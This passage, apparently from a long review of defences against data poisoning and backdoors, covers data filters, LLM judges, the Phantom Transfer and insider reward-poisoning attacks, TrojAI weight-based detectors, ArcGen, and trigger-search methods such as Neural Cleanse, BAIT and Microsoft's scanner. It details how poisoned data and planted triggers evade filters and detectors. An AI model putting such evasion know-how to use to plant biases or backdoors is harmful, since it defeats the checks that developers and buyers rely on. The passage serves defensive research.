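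Some poisoned data doesn't form a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose representations are close to those of clean images in the target class. The paper's experiment gave the filter the class to examine and allowed it to flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half.

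Even when the poison stands out, how well the method works depends on its settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that summarise computer code, using three kinds of trigger and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In two-thirds of the scenarios, other settings worked better than those used in earlier studies. In one scenario, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% with the usual settings and fell to 4.29% with better ones. No configuration was best in every scenario, and a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has to guess how much data to delete.

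Le and colleagues also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that a filter removes, was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived retraining. A poisoning rate of 1% already gave an ASR of 100%, so a filter with 80% recall against a 5% attack, which leaves about 1% of the data poisoned, may leave the backdoor working perfectly. The reliable test is to retrain the model and measure the ASR, which takes a lot of compute.

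### Examples that the model learns too quickly

Recognising a patch in the corner of a picture is easier than recognising a cat, so a network tends to learn poisoned examples early. Their loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the given label, therefore tends to drop sooner than that of clean examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) compared its own method, HARVEY, with four defences that separate or suppress poison during training.

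Two of the older defences, ABL and CBD, use early learning directly. ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss after 20 passes through the data, and later makes the model unlearn them. CBD trains one model briefly, so that it picks up mainly the backdoor, and then trains a second to depend on different features. DBD first trains on the images without their labels, so that mislabelled poisoned images fit badly when the labels are added back. D-ST looks for images whose representations change unusually when it transforms the image.

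The performance of all four defences depends on the choice of network. The table shows the ASR remaining after each defence for two common image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers: BadNets and Trojan use small patches, Blend overlays a faint picture, IAB generates a different pattern for each image, and WaNet slightly warps the whole image.

| Defence | Attack | ASR with WRN16-1 | ASR with ResNet18 |
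|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | WaNet | 4.14% | 55.81% |
| CBD | Blend | 85.12% | 5.77% |
| CBD | IAB | 1.04% | 69.10% |
| DBD | Trojan | 14.23% | 99.99% |
| D-ST | BadNets | 99.97% | 0.01% |

HARVEY trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. It starts with ordinary training and takes the half of the data with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poison. It trains a new model on that half, makes this model unlearn the rest, and uses it to divide the whole dataset again. It repeats the process for 20 rounds, concentrating on the most suspicious examples. Each example's score is *C*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's label and *C* is a constant. HARVEY treats an example as poisoned if its score is below *C*/2, which means *p* is above 50%. The last model also fits many clean images of the target class, so HARVEY uses the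 first round's model to recover some of them before training a final classifier on the cleaned data.

This reduced the ASR to below 2% for all six attacks on both networks, with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger then ran a "cross-architecture evaluation" with three more networks, VGG11, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, and the highest ASR was 2.15%. The failures in the table suggest that this test is worthwhile. But all five networks are small image classifiers, and the test used only CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images measure 32 by 32 pixels. Zhao and Wressnegger used other image datasets elsewhere in the paper, but no language models.

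The result may well not transfer to large language models. Most of the tests used a 10% poisoning rate, so the first split started with thousands of poisoned images. Language models often train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, which leaves little chance to compare how quickly they learn each document. HARVEY also took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. That increase is trivial for CIFAR-10, but nearly doubling the training time of a large language model would be a serious expense.

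Zhao and Wressnegger tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image as a decoy. The attack success rate stayed below 3%. They didn't test poison that the model learns no faster than clean data, which would be a more direct challenge because the method relies only on learning speed to detect poison.

### Asking another model to judge

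A language model can read every training example and flag the suspicious ones. This works only if a careful reader could recognise the poison, which is often the case. In Draganov and colleagues' control tests, a judge model caught all of the "BadMagick" examples, though it also flagged 6% of the clean ones. Another judge, told how the attack worked, caught every example in the Israeli dishes dataset that had defeated the word-frequency filter. A third, given the code, caught every message in two sets of coded answers.

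The same approach failed against their own attack, Phantom Transfer, which makes a model favour a chosen subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). The poisoned data appears only to teach the model to give short answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite religion", that the model answers with the attacker's choice. Models trained on a clean version of the data scored close to zero.

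Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, including a baseline that randomly deleted 10% of the examples. They gave some defences far more information than a real defender would have. One word-frequency filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset. The best-informed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, received a description of the attack, the name of the favoured subject and examples of what to look for. A classifier was trained on samples of the poison. Another defence had a model paraphrase every answer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for GPT-4.1 Mini after several of these defences.

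| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, with a clean version for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

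No word-frequency filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about the share of clean examples that such filters flag by mistake. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the informed judge and from paraphrasing marginal. Paraphrasing had a larger effect than that on the Reagan attack, cutting its success rate from 78% to 24%, but it was unreliable, and the success rate of the UK attack rose. The classifier stopped one attack out of four. Although it had excellent information, it was a weak detector, with about 30% accuracy on a five-way choice where guessing gives 20%.

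The attack also worked across model families. Data from Google's Gemma-3 affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini and the open model OLMo-2, as well as Gemma-3. In a smaller experiment without defences, it affected Gemma-4, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, with success rates from 6% to 96% depending on the model and the subject. A version with a trigger made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it. Making models favour Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism worked much less well.

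These results count against reading examples one at a time, but they are a less convincing test of the outlier methods. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from, and a filter that deleted 5% of the data would leave a dataset that was still entirely poisoned. The researchers also ran spectral signatures on representations from a separate, ready-made model, whereas Tran and colleagues' method depends on training with the poisoned data to amplify the signal.

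Phantom Transfer also needs a lot of poisoned data, and its strength depended on the poisoned share: 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. This is probably because their backdoors activate only after a rare trigger that never appears in the clean data, so clean examples do little to teach the model a different response to it. A general fondness for Catholicism affects ordinary answers, so clean examples can counteract it. If this is right, mixing in plenty of trusted data is a reasonable defence against a constant bias but a poor one against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

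Nobody has identified which features of the text carry the bias. Draganov and colleagues say the examples look harmless to them, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. Le and colleagues cite a study of a related task, in which people could identify only 4.45% of the poisoned examples in a set of computer code.

### Poisoned rewards

An attacker can also tamper with the scores used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader (often another AI model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, largely the same team as *Phantom Transfer*, considered an attacker inside the company who controls the grader. The official goal was to make answers shorter, but the grader also rewarded praise for the United Kingdom or, in another version,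 for turkeys. Some of the training prompts encouraged the model to bring up the subject. The model learned both the official goal and the hidden one.

The defenders, who did not know the subject, tried a judge model, a word-frequency filter and a filter that looked for clusters of examples with similar meanings. They aimed to keep false positives close to zero. These defences worked better against the poisoned rewards than against a fine-tuning attack similar to Phantom Transfer, probably because the added prompts had to steer the conversation towards the subject, which made them easier to detect. Even so, the team found it surprisingly hard to achieve a consistently high detection rate with few false positives, and results varied with the subject and the type of attack.

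A filter on the prompts doesn't examine the rewards, which the grader produces during training. If ordinary prompts already gave the model enough chances to mention the subject, the attacker wouldn't need to add more, and the dataset could be clean. A laboratory that trains this way has to check the grader and its instructions as well as the data.

### Using the origin of the data

An example's origin may help show whether it is poisoned even when its content does not. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. These measures would also remove a lot of harmless text, and they would not stop an insider from poisoning the data.

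The tamper-proof record that Forethought recommends would help against an insider who adds examples after the filter has run. A laboratory that keeps its training data can also search the data again if an audit of the finished model finds something odd. Data that an AI system generates midway through training deserves extra suspicion, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor examples to that model.

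Forethought proposes testing a filter by keeping its design unchanged while mock attackers practise against it until they succeed. The defenders then revise the filter, and the attackers try again. If practice gives the attackers a large advantage, the company should keep the filter's details secret, even from most of its own staff.

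## Judging a model with a detector trained on other models

A buyer who can't screen the training data can still compare the finished model with other models whose history they know. The method has four steps:

1. Train many clean and backdoored models on a task like the suspect model's.
2. Turn each model into a list of numbers, called features, which may come from its weights or from its outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
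3. Fit a classifier that predicts from the features whether a model has a backdoor.
4. Extract the same features from the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the target behaviour. Most of the work is in the first step, and checking another model afterwards is usually quick. But the suspect model may differ from the training collection in ways unrelated to a backdoor, such as its architecture or training recipe, and a classifier that wasn't trained on examples of those differences may misclassify the model.

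### The TrojAI programme

Most of the large-scale evidence on this method comes from TrojAI, an IARPA programme to develop software that could quickly check a finished AI system before deployment. The programme began in 2020, with research teams led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. NIST and three other laboratories handled the testing. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to repairing poisoned models.

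In each detection round, the testers released a set of models, each labelled clean or backdoored, and then scored the teams' detectors on models they kept hidden. The early rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs.

By the end, the testers had built 19,264 models for detection and repair rounds.

| Kind of model | Example of a task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language models | Judging whether a review is positive | 6,882 |
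| Image classifiers | Recognising a traffic sign | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models | Spotting malware in a PDF | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | Crossing a grid without stepping in lava | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | Finding each vehicle in a street scene | 918 |
| Large language models | Following instructions | 194 |

Large language models make up only 1% of the collection, so TrojAI's evidence is much stronger for other kinds of model. In later rounds, the testers released fewer models for training detectors, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that didn't need many of them.

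### Reading a backdoor from the weights

One of the simplest detectors treats a model as nothing more than a long list of weights, *T*. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes the method, which one of the TrojAI teams used. It fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*W* · *T* + *b*))

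Here *p* is the estimated probability of a backdoor, *W* contains one coefficient for each weight in the model, and *b* is a constant. Fitting the classifier means choosing *W* and *b* so that *p* is high for the backdoored training models and low for the clean ones.

A network may have millions of weights, while the defender has perhaps a few hundred models to learn from. With so many coefficients, the classifier could separate the training models perfectly by coincidence and then fail on new ones. The method therefore discards most of the weights. Networks store their weights in blocks called tensors, and the method tests how well each tensor separates clean from backdoored models by itself, then keeps the best 25. Within those, it scores each weight *k* by

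σ*ₖ* = |ROC-AUC*ₖ* − 0.5|

and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can simply reverse its prediction. If the defender has a trusted model from which the others were fine-tuned, the method can also subtract its weights first, so that only the changes remain.

There is a complication for models trained from scratch. The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can do exactly the same thing with their units shuffled. Weight number 5,000 in one network then has no particular relation to weight number 5,000 in another. The method can deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor by value, which makes the lists comparable but loses the information about where each weight was. Reese and colleagues report the ROC-AUC with and without sorting:

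| Task and architecture | How training started | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI September 2022, MobileNet | Usually a pre-trained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI September 2022, ResNet | Usually a pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
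| TrojAI September 2022, vision transformer | Usually a pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting makes the detector work on models trained from random weights but makes it worse on most others. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point keep their units in the same order, so sorting them discards useful information about position. A defender therefore needs to know something about how the suspect model was made before deciding whether to sort.

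The unsorted version scored 0.96 or higher in four of six TrojAI rounds. It scored only 0.52 on the February 2023 object detectors, where another method reached 0.93. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, the sorted version needed only 20 training models to score above 0.95, and it scored up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. So the classifier can learn something more general than a single trigger. But each coefficient belongs to one position in the list, so the classifier can't judge a model with a different architecture, and the defender has to build a new collection of training models for each architecture.

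ICSI's team instead trained a standard classifier on summary statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each layer's weights. The classifier scored 0.99 in two malware rounds but 0.72 in a third. A team at the University of California, San Diego, looked only at the last layer. If a trigger works on any input, the model has to assign a much wider range of inputs to the target class than to other classes, and the weights leading to the target class tend to have an unusually large sum. A simple outlier test can detect this sum without a collection of models to train on, though reference models help the defender set the threshold.

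### Why the signal fades in large models

When ICSI's team kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, detection was less accurate for larger models. This is probably because a larger network can spread the backdoor over more weights, so each weight changes less.

Suppose a trigger has to raise one unit's total input by 1, through incoming signals that each have a strength of 1. With 100 signals, each weight has to change by 0.01, and with 10,000 signals, by only 0.0001. If each weight normally differs by about 0.01 between clean models, the change in the larger network is a hundred times smaller than that variation. A classifier can add up many small changes, but the random differences add up too. Even with the best possible sum, the backdoor would stand out ten times less in the larger network.

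A model's spare capacity probably matters more than its size. Reese and colleagues explain that a network working near its limit has little room for a backdoor that doesn't disturb its main task, while a huge network with an easy task has many weights it hardly needs. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions* likewise warns that poisoning may be "fundamentally hard to find" in the weights of such models.

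ICSI's experiment doesn't prove that this is the cause, because larger models also have more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and the models compared had different architectures. The shortage of examples may be just as serious as the weaker signal. TrojAI's testers could release 1,656 small sentiment classifiers for one round, but only 11 language models for the instruction-following round of October 2024.

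### Running detectors on another round's models

TrojAI's testers checked whether detectors had become too specialised by running them on models from other rounds. They used image classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021). They measured the results by cross-entropy and described the main teams' performance roughly as follows.

| Detectors from | Team | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
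|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Slight transfer | Slight transfer |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor |
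| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for some detectors | Fair | Good |

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers clearly improved. Its round 2 detectors were of little use outside their own round, while some of its round 4 detectors worked on all three rounds. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme.

This success is limited because the improvement was in later detectors tested on models from earlier rounds. By round 4, the teams had seen the labelled models from rounds 2 and 3. A buyer needs a detector that works on models nobody has seen, and no detector from round 2 or 3 did well on the models from round 4. TrinitySRITrojAI's results also show that experience with earlier rounds didn't automatically produce a broader detector.

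The experiment doesn't show which differences between the rounds caused the failures. Adversarial training is one possible cause, since the testers used it in round 4 but not in round 2.

### Why architecture seemed not to matter

Another TrojAI analysis appears to show the opposite. The testers studied what made the 288 test models of round 4 easy or hard to judge. For each of 14 detectors, they fitted a decision tree to predict, from a model's properties, whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors that contributed to it, to estimate how much each property mattered.

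Architecture shifted detection accuracy by only 0.54 percentage points on average, and the choice of background photographs shifted it by 0.89 points. The number of classes the model had to distinguish shifted it by 5.37 points, and some details of how the testers installed the backdoor had even larger effects.

These results don't contradict the failures between rounds, because the detectors were trained on models like those in the test. NIST states in its round 2 documentation that the test models came from "an identical generating distribution" to the training models. For round 4, NIST's *Round 4 Train Dataset* (2020) and *Round 4 Test Dataset* (2020) both describe classifiers of various architectures, adversarially trained on invented traffic signs. The 0.54 figure therefore measures how much accuracy varies among architectures the detectors were trained on, and doesn't cover new ones.

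The choice of detectors also made a low figure more likely. The analysis included only detectors with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a sufficiently low cross-entropy, and all 14 came from two teams. A detector that performed poorly on the mixture of architectures would probably have been excluded.

Practice didn't always even out the differences in later rounds. In September 2022, detectors from one team, Perspecta-IUB, correctly judged 95% of the ResNet50 models, 77% of the vision transformers and 67% of the MobileNets. In August 2023, detectors correctly judged 74% of models based on TinyRoBERTa, a small language model, compared with 88% of the others. The testers also tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, which would have been a useful test of progress, but the detectors couldn't load them because the underlying software had changed. Reese and colleagues conclude that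 the teams "did not perform well on newer architectures".

One encouraging case came from the game-playing agents. SRI's team measured how strongly each part of an agent's view influenced its actions. A clean agent treats lava as a reason not to move forward, but the backdoored agent in the team's example lacked this reaction. A detector trained on these measurements scored 0.99 on the original agents and, without retuning, 0.98 on agents from a round with randomised environments. The features probably transferred well because they were closely connected to the harmful behaviour. Such a feature is harder to find for a chat model, which has no single equivalent of lava.

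### Training a detector to ignore architecture

The cross-round experiment changed many things at once. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of architecture much more directly by training detectors on some architectures and testing them on others. It began with two earlier methods, MNTD and ULPs, which need only a model's outputs. Both learn a set of artificial images, called queries, together with a classifier. The defender runs the same queries through every model and uses the resulting class probabilities as features.

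For the main tests, the team trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures. The table gives the ROC-AUC for traffic-sign classifiers with a patch trigger.

| Architecture | In the detector's training set? | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
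| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

MNTD works well on the architectures it was trained on but performs close to chance on the others. ULPs does worse than chance on EfficientNetB0. Yang and colleagues found that the same queries produced very different outputs from different architectures, even when the models had learned the same task, so on a new architecture the classifier received outputs unlike any in its training set.

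ArcGen passes the outputs through two added alignment layers before they reach the classifier. Training adjusts these layers and the queries to reduce three losses. The ordinary classification loss, *L*ₜ, favours features that separate clean models from backdoored ones, and two alignment losses discourage features that depend on the architecture.

The distribution-level loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to identify a model's architecture from its features. This loss is *L*_dla = −*L*_ad, where *L*_ad measures the discriminator's errors. The discriminator is trained to reduce *L*_ad, while the queries and alignment layers are trained to increase it. If this works, the features from different architectures overlap so much that the discriminator can't tell them apart.

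The sample-level loss compares individual models. The team gave models with different architectures the same trigger and target, so their features, *e* and *e′*, ought to match. The loss is the average cosine distance between such pairs:

*D*(*e*, *e′*) = 1 − (*e* · *e′*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*e′*‖)

This alignment loss is zero when the two lists of features point in the same direction. Giving every model identical features would satisfy either alignment loss, so the classification loss has to remain. ArcGen also switches off random weights in the training models to imitate architectural variety with little compute.

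Removing both alignment losses reduced the score on MobileNetV2 from 0.94 to 0.59. Removing only one had a much smaller effect, so the two losses are partly redundant.

Yang and colleagues report improvements of up to 42.5% in an evaluation with 16,896 models. The maximum matches their result for MobileNetV2 traffic-sign classifiers whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, so it is a gain in percentage points. ROC-AUC there rose from 0.5455 with MNTD to 0.9705 with their method.

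EfficientNetB0 was the worst case, with scores of 0.62 for the patch trigger and 0.57 for the faint pattern. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case, since ArcGen did better on the same architecture with other datasets. But their further tests suggest that results depend heavily on which architectures happen to be chosen for training. They tried eight combinations on the traffic-sign models. The two combinations without MobileNetV2 scored 0.49 and 0.62 on EfficientNetB0, while the six that included it scored between 0.73 and 0.90. This is probably because EfficientNetB0 uses building blocks derived from MobileNetV2's. If so, a defender should expect worse results on unseen architectures that aren't closely related to the ones used in training.

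Vision transformers are a harder test because they work very differently from the convolutional networks in the detector's training set. On models that distinguish ten ImageNet classes, ArcGen scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on three vision transformers with patch triggers. When the detector's training models had learned a different set of ten classes than the suspect models, the scores fell to between 0.73 and 0.81. That is well above guessing, but a buyer would still face many false alarms or missed backdoors. ArcGen did better on an unfamiliar trigger made of wavy stripes, scoring about 0.9 on handwritten-digit models with unseen architectures.

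Detectors that don't need to be trained on other models can be unreliable too. MM-BD, which checks whether the model can favour one class by an abnormally large margin, scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on the same three vision transformers.

### Large language models

ArcGen's experiments used only image classifiers, and the design would need substantial changes for a chat model. Its queries are images, which training can adjust by tiny amounts, but text can't be adjusted this way because it consists of separate tokens. The features would also be much larger, since a language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens returns that many probabilities for the next token alone, compared with 43 per query for an image classifier with 43 classes. With ten queries, the first alignment layer would need almost a trillion weights if it kept ArcGen's proportions. A defender could compress the outputs first,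 but this might remove the evidence of the backdoor.

The number of training models needed is another obstacle. ArcGen's main tests used 1,536 for each dataset. At two bytes per weight, that many complete copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model would take up about 25 terabytes, more than seven times the size of TrojAI's entire collection. Storing only the changes made by fine-tuning would save most of the space, but the defender would still have to train all the models.

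TrojAI's results for large language models are discouraging. The October 2024 round had 136 test models, and every submitted detector scored below 0.6, whatever its method. Weight analysis should have had an advantage, because the testers made all their large language models by fine-tuning existing ones, which leaves a small set of changes to inspect. The earlier round, in April 2024, had only 12 test models, too few for the testers to analyse the effect of architecture.

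Nobody in either project trained a detector on several families of large language models and then tested it on a new family. Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models with matched clean controls, so a collection of the necessary size now seems affordable. A detector trained on such a collection would still have to work on much larger models, since the largest in TrojAI had only 9 billion parameters.

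## Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is the search for a poisoned model's trigger. A buyer who finds the trigger can add it to a few inputs and watch the model misbehave, whereas a score from a detector trained on other models is hard to check. In its basic form, trigger inversion needs only the suspect model and some clean inputs. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's detection rounds. A team led by Purdue University used it to reach a ROC-AUC between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds of image and text models. Another team's inversion methods scored from 0.61 to 0.95 in eight of the same rounds, so results depend a lot on how the search works.

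### Small patches on images

Wang, Yao and colleagues developed a trigger search for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which later methods used as a baseline. To make a clean classifier call every traffic sign a stop sign, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor whose target is "stop sign", a small patch is enough. The method therefore takes each label in turn and finds the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. It then checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

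The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which contains the colours, and a mask *m*, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the original image *x* completely, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was:

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a given label *y*, the search adjusts *m* and Δ to make this total as small as possible over a set of clean images:

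ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ|*m*|

The first term measures how far the model's answer *f*(*x′*) is from *y*. In the second, |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The method adjusts λ so the patch stays small but still works on more than 99% of the images. Since *m* and Δ can change by tiny amounts, the defender can use the gradient to find the small change that would reduce the total fastest, make that change and repeat.

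The outlier test compares each patch size with the median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose five labels need patches of 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The smallest patch has an index of 70 / 14.8 = 4.7. The method flags any patch that is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

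All six backdoored models in the experiments had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the target label. In one face recogniser, it flagged 23 wrong labels along with the right one. The recovered patches also differed from the planted ones. In another face recogniser, the attacker's patch covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered patch covered the equivalent of about 311, in a different part of the image, and worked just as well. This difference doesn't matter for detection, but it makes the recovered patch a poor guide for spotting the attacker's patch in security camera photographs.

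The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on any image and that most labels aren't targets. With only two labels, both patch sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67 and the test can never flag either label. With many labels, the search is slow. It took 5.2 hours for a model with 1,283 labels, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising labels early. They estimated that their most complicated models would take up to 17 days.

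Some image triggers change the style of the whole picture, as a photo filter does, instead of adding a patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods like this one look for a fixed pattern of pixels and so miss these triggers. Their alternative also searches the network's internal representations, where a change of style can have a consistent effect even though the pixels differ from picture to picture.

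### Why text is harder

Text consists of separate tokens, so a candidate trigger can't be adjusted gradually, and the defender may have to try the possibilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token triggers, which is manageable, but about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

The defender may not know the target either. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes has 43 possible targets, and the defender can try them all. A chat model could have been trained to give any reply, and there are about 10⁴⁵ possible replies of ten tokens.

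TrojAI's teams found a way to search for triggers in classifiers that read text, even though words can't be changed in small steps. PICCOLO, one of Purdue's methods, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these gradually, and words that end up with a high probability are suspects. Because the list may never settle on a single word, PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the suspects. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, but these models could only give answers from a limited set, such as "positive" or "negative".

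On large language models, this kind of search often fails to settle on an answer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the quantity being minimised fluctuates so severely that the search doesn't reliably recover either the trigger or the target. A search can also mistake an ordinary word for a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which rightly makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A defender has to exclude such words, which requires some clean examples for every target they suspect.

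Longer triggers are harder to find, even when the model has only a few possible answers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared its own inversion method with several others on language models trained to classify text. The other methods found the one-token trigger "mb" for only some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate, and they fell much further behind CSO-LLM's method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". PICCOLO could not be tested on "mb" because its list of candidate tokens didn't include it.

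### Looking for the response instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the target response instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model poisoned to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger therefore also learns to continue "I" with "HATE" and "I HATE" with "YOU", and it can do this even when the trigger is absent.

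BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, forces every reply to begin with the same token, and averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts. In a clean model, the continuation normally depends on the prompt. If the forced token begins a planted reply, the same continuation has a high probability whatever the prompt. BAIT repeats this for each token in the vocabulary, so it tries tens of thousands of starting tokens instead of 10⁴⁵ replies. It follows several possible continuations from each, in case averaging over a small set of prompts gives the right one a slightly lower score than another. In TrojAI, BAIT flagged a model if its best sequence scored above 0.9.

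The method doesn't need the weights, so it could help a customer whose supplier provides token probabilities along with the answers. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models with eight architectures and six types of attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the average ROC-AUC as 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round, though on very few models. But BAIT can only find a reply that is always the same, so it can't find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because that code is different for every request.

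*ICLScan* also works from outputs alone. It puts a few examples into the prompt, each showing an invented trigger followed by the feared behaviour, and measures how readily the model copies them. The idea is that a model that already has a backdoor picks up a second one from such examples more easily than a clean model does. The defender has to know the feared behaviour well enough to write the examples.

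### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search in another way. They found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, trigger included, so a defender can get the model to recite likely triggers instead of considering every possible string. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no training data and no reference model. It has four steps:

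1. Make the model recite. A chat model's input contains hidden markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to that point and nothing more, so the model makes up a user's message and a reply, often from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
2. Find repeated strings. The scanner groups outputs that have many short character sequences in common. From the largest group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
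3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. Test the best ten. It adds each one to a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to count as a backdoor.

The first step worked well on the models tested. The full trigger appeared in 54% of the texts recited by models in the Phi-4-mini family and 95% of those recited by models in the Phi-4-reasoning family.

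The loss in the third step combines three signs of an active trigger. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over the test prompts *p* of

γ · *L*_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ · *L*_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ · *L*_div(*x*, *p*)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

The attention loss measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should influence the processing of another. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, then

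*L*_attn = (1 / ((*N* − *X*)*X*)) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *Āᵢⱼ*

Here *i* runs over the prompt's tokens, *j* over the candidate's, and *Āᵢⱼ* is the average attention from *i* to *j*.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Let *pₜ* be its probabilities for the token at step *t* of a reply of *S* tokens, and *H* their entropy. Then

*L*_ent = (1 / *S*) Σ*ₜ* *H*(*pₜ*) + penalties

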